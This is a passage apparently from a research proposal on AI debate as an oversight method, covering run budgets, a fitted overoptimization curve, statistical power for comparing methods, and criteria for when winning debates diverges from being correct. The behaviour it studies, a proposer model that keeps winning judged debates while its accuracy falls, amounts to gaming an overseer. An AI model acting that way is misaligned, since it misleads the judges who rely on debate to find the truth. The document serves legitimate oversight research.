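
Every run should continue well past the point where the single player's accuracy peaked. I suggest training until the proposer's KL divergence in debate is at least twice what the single player's was at that peak, and playing checkpoints against each other to check that both players are still learning.

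With three judges and three random seeds, the seven conditions that use a judge would need 63 runs, and RLVR would need three more. The open-model runs cost $2.50 per step. At that rate, a 500-step run would cost $1,250 and the whole experiment about $80,000. Larger models would cost far more. A first stage with one judge would need 24 runs and cost about $30,000.

A curve is most convincing if it predicts results that nobody used to draw it. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning is a reasonable starting point. If d is the square root of the proposer's KL divergence and c is the same quantity for the critic, one could try

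gain in accuracy = d(α − β ln d), with β = β₀ − γc

If γ is positive, pressure on the critic delays the peak. If γ is negative, the critic does more harm than good. The experimenter would fit the constants to the first 60% of the proposer's range, leaving out one critic speed, and predict the held-out results before looking at them. The experimenter should also make predictions with a simpler curve that rises and levels off. If the formula with a peak predicts no better than the simpler curve, there is no good evidence of a peak.

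### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose two methods have true accuracies p₁ and p₂, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each method answers its own set of questions, the number needed for each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 is the value for the significance level and 0.84 the value for the power. Telling 75% from 77% takes about 7,200 questions per method. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,100 per method, and telling it from 70% takes about 1,250.

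Giving both methods the same questions reduces this a lot, because easy questions are easy for both. What matters then is D, the share of questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong:

n = 7.85 × D / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Questions on which the methods differ | 75% against 77% | 75% against 80% |
|---|---|---|
| About 36% (as if unrelated) | 7,200 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 630 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 310 |

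Sampling more answers to each question is a poor substitute for more questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then m of them are equivalent to only m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent answers. With ρ = 0.6, eight answers are equivalent to about 1.5, and adding more can never raise that above 1.7. So 8,000 answers spread evenly over 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones.

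Repeated answers are more useful when both methods are tested on the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then cancels out. But training will help on some questions more than others, and repeated answers don't reduce that variation. If its standard deviation is 14 points and ρ is again 0.6, detecting a two-point gap requires about 3,300 questions with one answer each, 760 with eight answers each, or 390 with unlimited answers.

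None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs with different seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented but plausible figure), detecting a two-point gap takes about nine runs of each method, however many questions there are. A five-point gap takes only two or three. I would use three runs of each method to look for a large fall in accuracy, and nine only where a small difference matters, such as the one between the static critic and the equal critic.

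The experimenter should also find each run's peak on one half of the questions and measure its height on the other half. This removes the bias towards long plateaus.

### What would count as divergence

The clearest evidence that winning debates diverges from being right would be a proposer whose win rate against a fixed set of critics keeps rising while its accuracy falls at least five points below its peak. This should happen in most seeds and with more than one judge. J should also fall, since otherwise the accuracy loss may have another cause, such as unstable training.

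Evidence that winning more debates does not reduce accuracy would have to come from the same range of pressure. At twice the single player's peak divergence, the confidence interval for accuracy would need to rule out a fall of more than two points. Later proposers would also need to still be beating earlier ones, because the result would be inconclusive if the players had stopped improving.

A fall in judge accuracy alone should not count as divergence in the proposer's answers, because those answers kept improving in the open-model runs. It would still be a warning that J may be heading towards zero.

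Some results would support debate as a method but not the reasoning behind it. If the static critic kept accuracy as high as the trained critics did, the benefit would come from criticism, and competition would be unnecessary. If accuracy stayed high with the slow critic but fell with the fast one, debate would be safe only while the critic was kept from becoming too strong, and a developer without an answer key would need another way to tell when it had.
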